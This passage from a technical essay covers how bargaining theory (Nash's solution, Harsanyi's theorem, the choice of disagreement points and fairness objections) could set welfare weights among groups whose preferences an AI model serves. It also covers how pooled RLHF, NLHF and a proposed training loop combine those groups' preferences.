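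Party 1 gains half a unit for each extra unit it claims. If both parties claim 20, they are back to 50 each. If both claim 60, no division seems acceptable to both and the bargain fails, although almost any division would have been better for both than no agreement. In a real negotiation, party 2 could refuse and see whether party 1 walks away. A survey can't test a claim this way, so the developer would do better to look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as how many people actually switch to another product when theirs changes.

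People can also gain by misrepresenting their attitude to risk. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each bargainer chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk of breakdown. Identical bargainers split the pie equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that one gets less.

The Nash solution has the same property. Suppose two people are dividing $100. The first is risk-neutral, and the second has a utility equal to the square root of her share, so she is indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100. The Nash product is largest when she gets about $33. If she claims to value the coin toss at $50, she appears risk-neutral and gets $50. If she claims to love risk, the rule tosses a coin for the whole $100, which is worth only $25 to her, less than the $33 she would get by telling the truth.

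If the weights in a weighted sum are fixed, a group can't change the outcome by misreporting its disagreement payoff, but it can by scaling up its reported utilities. If group A multiplies its reported utilities by ten, the point on the quarter-circle that maximizes an equally weighted sum moves from (7.07, 7.07) to about (9.95, 1.00). A rating scale with fixed endpoints limits this exaggeration, although participants can still give every option the highest or lowest rating.

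Parties may try to influence the fallback without lying. *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that scales each party's utility so that the default is worth 0 and full control of the other party's decisions is worth 1, and then maximizes the sum. Readers of the post found a strange consequence. Suppose Alice owns 10 units of a resource, Carol owns 9, and both value it linearly. Control of Carol's decisions would bring Alice 9 units, and control of Alice's would bring Carol 10, so each unit counts for 1/9 if Alice gets it and 1/10 if Carol does. The rule therefore gives Alice everything. If someone offers Alice one more unit and Carol three more before they bargain, Alice would own 11 units and Carol 12, and the rule would give everything to Carol. Alice should therefore refuse the offer, even though it would give both of them more to start with.

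The incentive is weaker under the Nash solution, but it remains. When two parties divide 100 units, raising one party's disagreement payoff by 1 and the other's by 3 reduces the first party's final share by 1. If the current model is the fallback for the next negotiation, each group therefore has a reason to oppose interim improvements that would help the other group more than itself.

### Mutual advantage and threat advantage

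Even with accurate payoffs and no threats, it isn't obvious why the resulting weights should have any moral authority. One answer is that morality is a set of rules that everyone gains by accepting. The philosopher David Gauthier defended this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and the economist Ken Binmore, who helped develop the bargaining models described earlier, defended a version of it in *Game Theory and the Social Contract*. The view is appealing because it gives people a reason to comply that doesn't depend on benevolence or a shared idea of the good. A group that does worse under a shared policy than without it has no such reason.

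Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related argument about AI. They doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences, and they think no developer who could realistically build an impartially benevolent AI planner has an incentive to. They would instead align each AI system with norms that its stakeholders negotiate for its role. Largely self-interested parties could accept such norms because each party benefits. The parties wouldn't have to negotiate every detail, and where negotiation is impractical, developers could use the norms that people would agree to if they did negotiate.

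This argument supports agreement but gives only limited support to Nash weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards and principles, whereas the Nash solution needs a numerical utility for each party. They also lean towards requiring developers to justify an AI system's goals to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject, which is a more demanding idea of fairness than mutual benefit.

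Mutual advantage also does not determine the weights, since even (9.9, 1.41), which concedes very little to group B, is better for both groups than refusal. Equal exponents rule that outcome out, but they are justified only by Nash's symmetry axiom, which needs its own defence.

John Rawls objected to the role of the fallback, writing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He had in mind an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which a trumpeter and a pianist live next door to each other and can't enjoy playing at the same time. The trumpeter would rather they both played at once than neither did, while the pianist prefers silence. Braithwaite's bargaining analysis gives the trumpeter more evenings only because he minds the noise less.

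Amartya Sen made a similar objection in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Where jobs are scarce, workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a contract. The agreement leaves them better off than starving, and a bargaining model may predict it correctly, but Sen denied that this makes it desirable. The Nash solution is designed to reflect such weak bargaining positions. In a two-party bargain, lowering one party's disagreement payoff, with everything else unchanged, never improves that party's outcome and usually makes it worse.

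Neither objection shows that the weights are badly defined or that they fail to predict agreements. Both deny that a prediction of what people would accept from a weak position is a standard of fairness. (What people themselves judge to be a fair compromise is a separate, empirical question.)

### Rights or equality as the starting point

Contractarians can reply that they never meant to start from just any fallback. Gauthier excludes advantages that people gain by making others worse off. Binmore starts from the status quo but has people bargain as if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe both views as requiring that everyone benefit relative to a fair initial bargaining position.

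In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, Studtmann (2025) responds to Rawls by treating disagreement points as rights. Under a moral rule that combines Kantian and utilitarian ideas, the parties must select the highest disagreement points, which he argues equalizes their bargaining power. He then derives a "Kantian solution" for dividing the remaining gains. This solution satisfies symmetry and several other fairness axioms but isn't always feasible, so he treats it as an ideal that practical rules like the Nash solution can approach.

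The trouble with this reply is that stronger rights leave less to bargain over. On the quarter-circle, rights that guarantee each group 5 leave the frontier between (5, 8.66) and (8.66, 5). Rights that guarantee each group 7 leave only the stretch between (7, 7.14) and (7.14, 7), where any efficient rule that respects them gives practically the same result.

Weaker rights leave more to be settled by bargaining, but the baseline still influences the outcome. With equal exponents, a baseline of (5, 2) leads to (8, 6), and a baseline of (2, 5) leads to (6, 8). Every point on this frontier that gives both groups something is the result of an equal bargain from some baseline. A developer that describes (8, 6) as a fair bargain between equals therefore has to explain why (5, 2) was the right baseline. It can't cite the weights as the reason, because they are a result of the calculation that starts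 from that baseline.

Choosing an equal baseline is also hard. If "equal" means equal utility, the developer needs a common unit and a common zero for people's utilities, which Nash's approach was meant to avoid. If it means giving everyone the same concrete fallback, the developer can avoid comparing utilities, but the parties' bargaining power may remain unequal. For example, withdrawing the model from everyone favours whichever group depends on it less.

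The developer must also decide whether a right should change the baseline or only set a minimum. Like an outside option, a right that only sets a minimum changes nothing if the outcome already respects it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a right that works more like a minimum, where copyright holders might have a veto over a model that generates copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

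Once we have defended a baseline and exponents, the bargain divides the remaining gains without needing a common unit of utility, and it leaves nobody below the baseline. But most of the moral case depends on the baseline, so a developer that starts from an unjust one can't make the outcome fair by bargaining correctly.

Powerful parties may also reject an agreement based on a fair baseline. *Gains from trade* imagines a galaxy-spanning republic bargaining with a slug that may own one leaf, and argues that the republic would not accept a rule that compares their utilities regardless of power. In the chatbot example, group B would reject a fair bargain worth 7.07 if it could get 8 from a competitor. The developer could concede the extra 0.93 to keep group B, but it would be doing so because of group B's power and shouldn't describe the concession as required by fairness.

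### Parties who cannot bargain, and preferences about other people

If morality consists of rules that everyone gains by accepting, people who can neither help nor harm others have little claim on them. Young children can't negotiate, and people who will live a century from now can't offer anything to people alive today. The Nash product includes only the parties the developer lists, so anyone left out has influence only through the preferences of those parties.

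A developer could appoint trustees for absent parties, but a trustee needs a utility function, a disagreement payoff and an exponent for the people she represents. A trustee for children can at least observe their circumstances. But children depend heavily on other people's decisions, so they may lose a great deal if bargaining breaks down, and parties with more to lose get less weight. A trustee who reports a child's vulnerability accurately can therefore reduce the child's influence.

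Future people raise a further problem, because today's decisions affect who will exist. Someone who will be born only if a certain agreement goes ahead has no disagreement payoff, so we can't calculate her gain. The exponents are also hard to set. If we count people equally and expect nine future people for every living one, future people get an exponent of 0.9. In a quarter-circle bargain with a disagreement point of (0, 0), living people would then get 3.16 and future people 9.49. Treating each generation as a single party would give both sides 7.07. Future people can't consent to either arrangement, so the fairness of the result depends on the trustee's judgement and on whoever chose the exponents.

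Preferences about how other people live cause trouble for a different reason. Suppose the developer can personalize the model so that group A gets verdicts and group B gets balanced summaries, and each group values this at 10. If the groups care only about their own conversations, they have no conflict. Now suppose group A also dislikes group B's getting summaries, which lowers A's utility by 6. The utilities for (A, B) are then (4, 10) under personalization, (10, 0) under verdicts for everyone, and still (0, 0) under refusal.

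With equal exponents, the Nash solution is a mixture of these two policies worth about (5, 8.33), in which group B gets unwanted verdicts in a sixth of its conversations. If group A's dislike costs it 8 instead of 6, that fraction rises to three eighths. The dislike has no effect here unless it costs group A more than 5. The rule treats group A's objection to other people's conversations like any other preference, so group B must give something up to satisfy it.

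The developer could exclude preferences of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish "welfare preferences", which concern only one's own life, from preferences that include moral and social considerations, and note that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. If the groups bargained only over welfare preferences, group B's conversations would stay as group B wants them.

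But the same exclusion would remove a parent's concern for her child and a citizen's concern for future generations. Unless trustees represent them, children and future people influence a bargain among living adults only through such concerns. A developer that excludes group A's objection but keeps the parent's concern has to decide before the bargaining starts which preferences about other people are legitimate.

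## One fixed objective or a new bargain for each decision

A developer that has settled the baseline, the exponents and the preferences that count still has to decide how often to bargain. It could hold a separate bargain for every kind of contested question, or bargain once over the model's whole policy and apply the resulting welfare weights to every later question. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that supports using one weighted sum throughout.

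### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent as well.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

To see why with two people, suppose that one shift in the probabilities of the outcomes raises only the first person's expected utility, by one unit, and another raises only the second person's, by one unit. Let w₁ and w₂ be the effects of these shifts on the group's expected utility. Any other shift changes the two people's expected utilities by some amounts b₁ and b₂. Combining b₁ times the first shift with b₂ times the second changes them by the same amounts, so by the third premise it also has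 the same effect on the group. That effect is b₁w₁ + b₂w₂, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves the underlying algebra for any number of people by induction.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A group that gives one person a weight of 0.99 and the other 0.01 meets all three premises, and so does a group that subtracts the second person's utility from the first's. A stronger third premise, that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, rules out the subtraction. But any positive weights still satisfy that premise, so the weights have to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison between people or a bargain.

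Small departures from unanimity don't overturn the conclusion. In the setting of *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), if a group's utility never goes far against a unanimous preference, it is close to some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights.

The Nash product satisfies the third premise, because it depends only on each person's expected utility. It fails the second.

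### A coin toss that beats both of its prizes

Peitler gives the example of an arbitrator who must award an indivisible item to one of two people. If each person values the item at 1 and gets 0 without it, awarding it to either one gives a utility product of 0. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The coin toss therefore ranks higher under the Nash rule than either of its outcomes.

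An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference because it violates independence, the condition that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. Awarding the item to the first person is the same as a coin toss in which she wins on either side. The rule ranks the two awards equally, so letting the second person win on one side should make no difference, but it raises the product from 0 to 0.25. The same problem can occur without zeros, since the coin flip in Stastny and colleagues' coordination game also had a larger product than either of its outcomes.

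One response is that the coin toss is better, because it gives both people a chance at something only one of them can have. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. If he is right, a group that wants a fair compromise should sometimes prefer a lottery to all of its prizes, and independence is a reasonable condition for a person but not for a group.

Peitler suspects that the coin toss appeals to us for other reasons. People may care about the procedure and mind losing a public toss less than being passed over, in which case the public toss leads to outcomes with higher utilities and a rational arbitrator can prefer it. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He sets these reasons aside by asking us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He also points out that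 the American Arbitration Association claims to be fair while deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. That comparison is weak because arbitrators usually decide which side has the better claim, whereas two groups can have equally legitimate preferences about how a model discusses politics.

The secret toss also creates a problem once the coin lands. If the first person wins, awarding the item has a Nash product of 0 and tossing again has a product of 0.25, so a group that applies the Nash rule again will toss again, and will do so after every toss. To award the item, the group has to treat the first toss as binding, on the grounds that the second person has had her chance. This is reasonable, but the group is then choosing a policy once and keeping to it, rather than applying the Nash product to each decision as it arises.

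### One bargain or two

Separate bargains can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose each contested question is equally likely to concern economic policy or nutrition. On economic questions, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0), where the model always answers as group A prefers, to (0, 2), where it always answers as group B prefers. On nutrition questions, the line runs from (2, 0) to (0, 10). Refusal is worth (0, 0) in both cases.

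With equal exponents, separate bargains give (5, 1) on economics and (1, 5) on nutrition, an average of (3, 3). If the groups bargain over the whole policy instead, they can agree that A gets its way on economics and B on nutrition, which gives (10, 0) and (0, 10), an average of (5, 5). This policy has the largest product of average gains, and maximizing an equally weighted sum on each question also selects it.

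The separate bargains do badly because they trade the groups' utilities at different rates. The conversion formula gives A and B welfare weights in the ratio 1 to 5 at (5, 1) and 5 to 1 at (1, 5). If B gives up its 1 unit on economics, A gains 5, and if A gives up its 1 unit on nutrition in return, B gains 5. Each group then gains 4 units over the two cases, or 2 on average. A policy is efficient in advance only if a single set of weights supports its choices in every case.

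Seeing this doesn't require comparing utilities between people. Group A's own choices between lotteries show that it cares five times as much about economics as about nutrition. A separate bargain over economics loses that information. The Nash solution doesn't depend on units, so A's utility can be divided by five without changing the solution, which turns the problem into an even contest over 2 units.

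Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about this effect. The first uses a linearity condition, under which the outcome for an uncertain problem as a whole is the average of the outcomes for its possible cases. It then makes no difference whether people choose before or after learning which case they are in. Linearity and Pareto optimality together imply that the rule is utilitarian. (For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) identifies exactly which rules qualify: utilitarian ones with a form of egalitarian tie-breaking.)

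The second theorem weakens linearity to concavity, which requires only that choosing early never leaves anyone worse off than waiting. Any rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be utilitarian or egalitarian.

| Rule | Average result if applied to each case | Result if applied to the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal exponents | (3, 3) | (5, 5) |
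| Equal gains | (1.67, 1.67) | (5, 5) |
| Equally weighted sum | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The relative utilitarian rule, which divides each party's gains by its largest possible gain, has the same problem if it normalizes each case separately. Every division then ties, so the rule permits (5, 1) and (1, 5). If it normalizes once over the whole policy, each group's largest possible gain is 6, and the sum selects (5, 5). Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, describes the rule as efficient in advance for a lottery over future bargaining problems. That is true if each party's largest gain, and therefore its weight, is the same in all of those problems, but here the largest gains differ. Peitler requires only that each choice fit some expected-utility preference, which may differ from one bargaining problem to the next.

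### Who would rather wait

The Nash solution is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so by the second theorem an early bargain must sometimes hurt someone. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the groups have no conflict and the best policy gives them (10, 1). In the second, they divide 10 units. If they wait and bargain separately in each case, they get (10, 1) and (5, 5), an average of (7.5, 3). A single early bargain gives each group an average of 5.25, because B gets 9.5 of the 10 units in the second case to make up for its small gain in the first. Both results are efficient. Group A would rather wait and group B would rather settle early, so a developer that chooses when they bargain also influences the outcome.

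Even when both groups prefer an early bargain, they may not want to keep to it. If economic and nutritional questions both keep coming up, each group can see that the other concedes in return. But if the uncertainty is resolved permanently in favour of economics, group B gets no more than it would have by refusing the bargain. The policy could guarantee the losing group a minimum in each case, but every unit of that guarantee lowers both groups' averages by 2. A guarantee of 1 unit brings the averages back to (3, 3).

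Attitudes to risk can also make separate bargains wasteful. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier dividing future profits. Each knows whether its own technology will be old or new, but not the other's, and both facts will be verifiable when the contract takes effect. Applying the Nash solution to each combination gives the supplier a third of the profit, which is $3 million or $4 million with an old chip and $4 million or $5 million with a new one. The supplier is risk-averse and would rather have a certain $3.5 million with an old chip and $4.5 million with a new one. This would leave the risk-neutral laptop maker's expected profit unchanged. The paper finds that on smooth frontiers, separate Nash bargains for each state are almost always inefficient when judged before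 the state is known.

The fallback can also be uncertain. On the quarter-circle from the running example, suppose the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 6) or (6, 0). Waiting to find out leads to (4.88, 8.73) or (8.73, 4.88), an average of 6.80 for each group. Settling now, with the average disagreement point of (3, 3), gives each 7.07. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) reports that theorists have turned the preference for settling early into an axiom, disagreement point concavity. The Nash solution doesn't always satisfy it. If the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0, 6), settling now gives (6.18, 7.86) and waiting gives an average of (5.98, 7.90), so group B slightly prefers to wait. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses axioms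 about uncertain fallbacks to characterize a family of rules that includes both the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

People who judge an agreement by their worst case have a different reason to avoid the Nash solution. If the disagreement point will be (0, 6) or (6, 0) and the groups wait to find out which, the Nash solution gives each group a gain of at least 2.73, while the equal-gains rule gives each 3.40 in both cases. Bossert and Peters show that a rule is efficient by this pessimistic standard only if, for a fixed feasible set, any change in the disagreement point moves everyone's gains in the same direction. The equal-gains rule has this property, but the Nash solution doesn't, because moving from one of these disagreement points to the other raises one group's gain and lowers the other's.

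### Keeping the weights when things change

A developer can combine the two approaches by using the Nash solution once, to choose a whole policy, and then applying the welfare weights it implies. A policy's expected utility is the average over the questions it will face, so a policy that maximizes the weighted sum overall also maximizes it on each question. After the bargain, the model can therefore act as a single expected-utility maximizer, and the violation of independence affects only the choice of weights.

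In the example with economics and nutrition, the weights are equal because each group gains 5. They don't need to be exact, since any ratio between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 selects the same policy. When the frontier is straight, the weights alone can't identify the agreement. Critch (2017) suggests a fix in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which is to make small changes to the parties' utilities so that the frontier curves slightly.

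Fixed weights need no revision when a foreseen case occurs, because the parties accounted for it when they bargained. Unforeseen changes are harder to handle. Suppose 90% of questions turn out to concern economics, when everyone had expected half. The fixed weights give the groups averages of 9 and 1. A new bargain would give them 7 and 1.4, with weights in the ratio 1 to 5. If the groups knowingly accepted the risk of such a shift, B has no claim to a new bargain. If the developer gave them a bad forecast, B can reasonably object that it never agreed to these odds.

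When a new party joins, the old weights don't determine the newcomer's weight. Suppose that groups A and B have equal weights on the quarter-circle, with refusal at (0, 0), and that group C joins with exactly the same utilities as B. Giving C the same weight as the others lowers A's utility from 7.07 to 4.47, while B and C get 8.94 each. A new bargain with equal exponents gives A 5.77 and the others 8.16 each. A loses less in the new bargain because its weight rises as its gain falls. A developer that adds members at a standard weight should therefore expect existing minorities to lose more than they would in a new bargain.

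The strongest practical reason to fix the weights is that neither group can then gain by improving its disagreement payoff or making threats after the weights are set. If group B raises its disagreement payoff from 0 to 6 after the bargain, a new bargain would move the outcome from (7.07, 7.07) to (4.88, 8.73), while fixed weights would leave it unchanged. But B will leave if it prefers a competitor's model to the outcome under fixed weights, so the developer may have to make an exception and raise B's weight just enough to keep it. Critch likewise warns that an efficient policy may give a party less than its best alternative to an agreement.

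### Stakeholders who expect different things

So far the groups have agreed about the probabilities. Critch considers two parties who jointly own a machine but disagree about what it will observe, and shows that any fixed set of weights can then be inefficient.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. No fixed weights produce the bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them values cake. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the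 cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. (At exactly one third or two thirds two options tie, but breaking the tie by colour still leaves one person with at most 20.)

Critch proves that for a policy to be Pareto optimal, the machine must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has observed. The proof uses an imaginary problem in which a weighted coin determines both whose beliefs are true and whose utility matters. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for this problem, for some weights on the coin. A machine solving the problem would use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the coin picked each party, and these probabilities are the new weights.

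Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Multiplying each weight by the probability that person gave to red yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, which normalize to 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted sum is then 27 if Alice gets the whole cake, 20 if they split it and 3 if Bob gets it. If a second cake looks green and their predictions are unchanged, the weights return to 0.5 each. Small differences in prediction compound quickly. If one party assigns 60% to each of ten observations that occur and the other assigns 50%, the first party's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

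When the parties share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum is a special case. If their beliefs differ, they can still bargain once, but the weights must then be updated by this formula. The initial weights still have to come from a bargain or some other source, because Pareto optimality doesn't rule out a policy that ignores one party completely.

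The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch calls a critical assumption. If Alice thought that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she would change her forecast instead of betting against his. The parties may also misreport their beliefs if doing so gets them more influence.

A more basic problem is that the gains from the bet exist only in the parties' conflicting forecasts. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but giving one person the whole cake delivers at most 30 in total, while splitting it delivers 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them. Unanimous support for a policy is weaker evidence in its favour when the supporters can't all be right about what it will do.

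The update also makes a group's influence over values depend on how well it forecasts. A group with poor information about the economy would gradually lose influence over how a model discusses economic justice, even if its members cared about the subject as much as anyone. A developer could avoid this by using one shared forecast and keeping the weights fixed. With a forecast of even odds and equal weights, the robot would split the cake. Alice and Bob would both object beforehand, but if the forecast is right, both would do better on average.

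## Training an AI system on a bargained objective

To train a model on the welfare weights, a developer needs an estimate of how much each group values each policy, whether the weights stay fixed or change with the evidence. The usual way to train a model on people's preferences, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), produces a single estimate for everybody.

### How pooled feedback combines people

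In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, which gives each answer y a number r(y). The developer then adjusts the language model's policy, meaning the probability with which it gives each answer, to earn a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model. (A popular variant, direct preference optimization or DPO, does this without a separate reward model.)

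The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, that someone prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 1 means that she picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, disagreement between groups looks like noise in one person's choices. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so if every pair appears equally often, answers with more wins get higher rewards. This ranking matches that of Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative she ranks below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the equivalence.

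Under Borda count, the winner can depend on which other answers people see. Suppose 55% of users rank a verdict first, a balanced summary second and a rambling answer last, while 45% rank the summary first, the rambling answer second and the verdict last. The verdict wins 55% of its comparisons. The summary wins 45% of its comparisons with the verdict and all of those with the rambling answer, which averages to 72.5%, so it gets the highest reward. Without the rambling answer, the verdict would have won. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that the link to Borda count may fail in practice, for instance if the developer oversamples long or controversial answers.

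Pooling can also hide a compromise. In an example from Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The two halves cancel out, so every answer wins half its comparisons and the pooled reward model can't tell them apart. With a separate reward model for each half, the product of rewards is 1/4 for B and zero for A and C. (A coin toss between A and C also has a product of 1/4, but Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give one answer per prompt.)

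### What pooling does to average utility

When people's reward differences are small, pooling their comparisons works quite well. For small z, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so an answer's win rate rises in proportion to the average reward difference. Pooled training then approximates a weighted utilitarian sum, in which each group's weight is its share of the comparisons. When differences are large, σ levels off near 1, so someone with a very strong preference can't influence the result more than by picking the same answer every time.

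*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger β means more consistent choices.

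For example, suppose β is 10. A tenth of users value the summary at 1 and the verdict at 0, while the rest value the verdict at 0.025 and the summary at 0. The summary's average utility is 0.1, more than four times the verdict's 0.0225. The verdict still wins 50.6% of comparisons, so pooled RLHF would train the model to give verdicts. This happens because most users slightly prefer the verdict and the minority cannot show how strongly it prefers the summary.

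If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most of order β². No method can guarantee less than about β/2 when each user supplies one comparison. If the policy has to stay close to the reference model, the sizes of the fitted rewards matter as well as their order, and RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can be unbounded even for a fixed β if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. In this setting DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

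These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, so they don't measure how far a typical deployed model falls short. They also average utilities across people on a common scale from 0 to 1. A developer who doubts that such a scale exists can't say how much the lost average utility matters, but should still worry that pooled data conceals a minority's strong preferences.

### Nash equilibrium is not Nash bargaining

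Gölz and colleagues find that *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves the best possible distortion of about β/2, with or without the limit on distance from the reference model. Despite its name, NLHF is unrelated to Nash's bargaining solution.

NLHF is based on a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the share of comparisons that its policy's answers win against the other's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching policies. Because the rules are the same for both players, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any alternative.

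The players in this game stand for candidate policies, not groups of users, and the game has no disagreement payoffs. Suppose 60% of users always prefer verdicts and 40% always prefer summaries. The NLHF policy always gives a verdict, because a verdict wins 60% of comparisons. A weighted Nash bargain with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, where refusal is worth nothing to either group, gives verdicts in 60% of conversations. NLHF needs to mix answers only when every answer loses to another.

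Some terms in alignment papers can be confused with the Nash bargaining solution. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) uses "Nash solution" for the equilibrium policy, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses "Nash policy".

Zhong and colleagues use the same kind of equilibrium for groups whose preferences are cyclic and therefore don't fit any reward model. They average the groups' win margins, so each group counts equally however many comparisons it supplies. If there are only two groups and both fit the Bradley–Terry model, this method picks the answer with the largest sum of rewards. This is because a group's margin, 2σ(z) − 1, is an increasing odd function of its reward difference z, so the sum of the two margins is positive exactly when the sum of the two reward differences is. With three or more groups, a majority with weak preferences can again defeat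 a minority that cares more, because σ levels off.

### A training loop

To train a model on a bargain, the developer has to keep the groups' comparisons separate. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Fit a reward model rᵢ to the comparisons of each group i.
2. Choose a disagreement policy and calculate dᵢ, its average reward for group i over a large sample of prompts.
3. Generate answers to the same prompts with the current model, and calculate its average reward Vᵢ for each group. The group's gain is gᵢ = Vᵢ − dᵢ.
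4. Set each welfare weight to wᵢ = αᵢ/gᵢ, the exponent divided by the gain.
5. Take a small RLHF step with the combined reward w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ.
6. Go back to step 3.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes bargaining as reinforcement learning with several objectives and a reference point and notes that designers usually leave the fallback implicit.

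The loop climbs the logarithm of the weighted Nash product,

J = α₁ ln(V₁ − d₁) + … + αₙ ln(Vₙ − dₙ).

Changing the model's parameters changes each Vᵢ but not dᵢ, so by the chain rule

∇J = (α₁/g₁)∇V₁ + … + (αₙ/gₙ)∇Vₙ.

RLHF already estimates gradients like ∇Vᵢ. It samples answers y from the model and averages rᵢ(y) times the gradient of the log-probability of y. This estimate is linear in the reward, so one update with the combined reward gives the whole sum of gradients.

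If two groups each have an exponent of 0.5 and their gains are 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. When scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the group with a quarter of the other's gain gets four times the weight.

Suppose these gains are the shares of conversations in which each group gets the answer it prefers. The update then moves the model from 80/20 towards giving the second group its preferred answer more often, and training settles at 50/50, where the weights are equal. The loop can reach this split because it recalculates the weights, whereas no fixed weights could single it out.

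The steps have to be small. If the developer trained the model all the way to the best policy for the current weights before recalculating them, the model could jump back and forth between policies forever, as Matveenko's procedure does on the quarter-circle.

The developer should also average the gains over all prompts before dividing. Calculating weights prompt by prompt would mean a separate bargain for each one, which can leave every group worse off.

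Normalizing the weights to sum to 1 changes the relative strength of the penalty that most RLHF systems apply for moving away from the reference model. In the example above, the raw weights add up to 3.125. Dividing them by 3.125 leaves the balance between the groups unchanged but makes the penalty 3.125 times stronger relative to the reward, and that factor changes as the gains change. Using the raw weights avoids this and keeps the result independent of the units of reward.

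Each exponent a developer tries requires another training run. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe an approach that needs less compute for rules based on weighted power means, a family that has the weighted Nash product as a limiting case. It replaces the original problem with a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems. They also report a version that needs almost no extra training because it combines policies already optimized for each objective. Another of their projects produces a small portfolio of policies that includes a near-optimal policy for each of a wide range of aggregation rules.

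### Starting from zero gain

The current model is a natural choice for both the disagreement policy and the starting point of training. If the developer uses it for both, every gain starts at zero and the weights are infinite. Maximizing the product instead of its logarithm doesn't help. For two groups with equal exponents, we can maximize g₁g₂, but its gradient, g₂∇V₁ + g₁∇V₂, is zero when both gains are zero, so training never starts.

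The same difficulty would arise in the framework that Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) present in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that picks at random between two options, and assume that utilities are linear in known features of the options. A single "impact" vector then determines how much each person gains from a model. The possible vectors form a convex set, so finding the best model for given welfare weights is a linear optimization problem.

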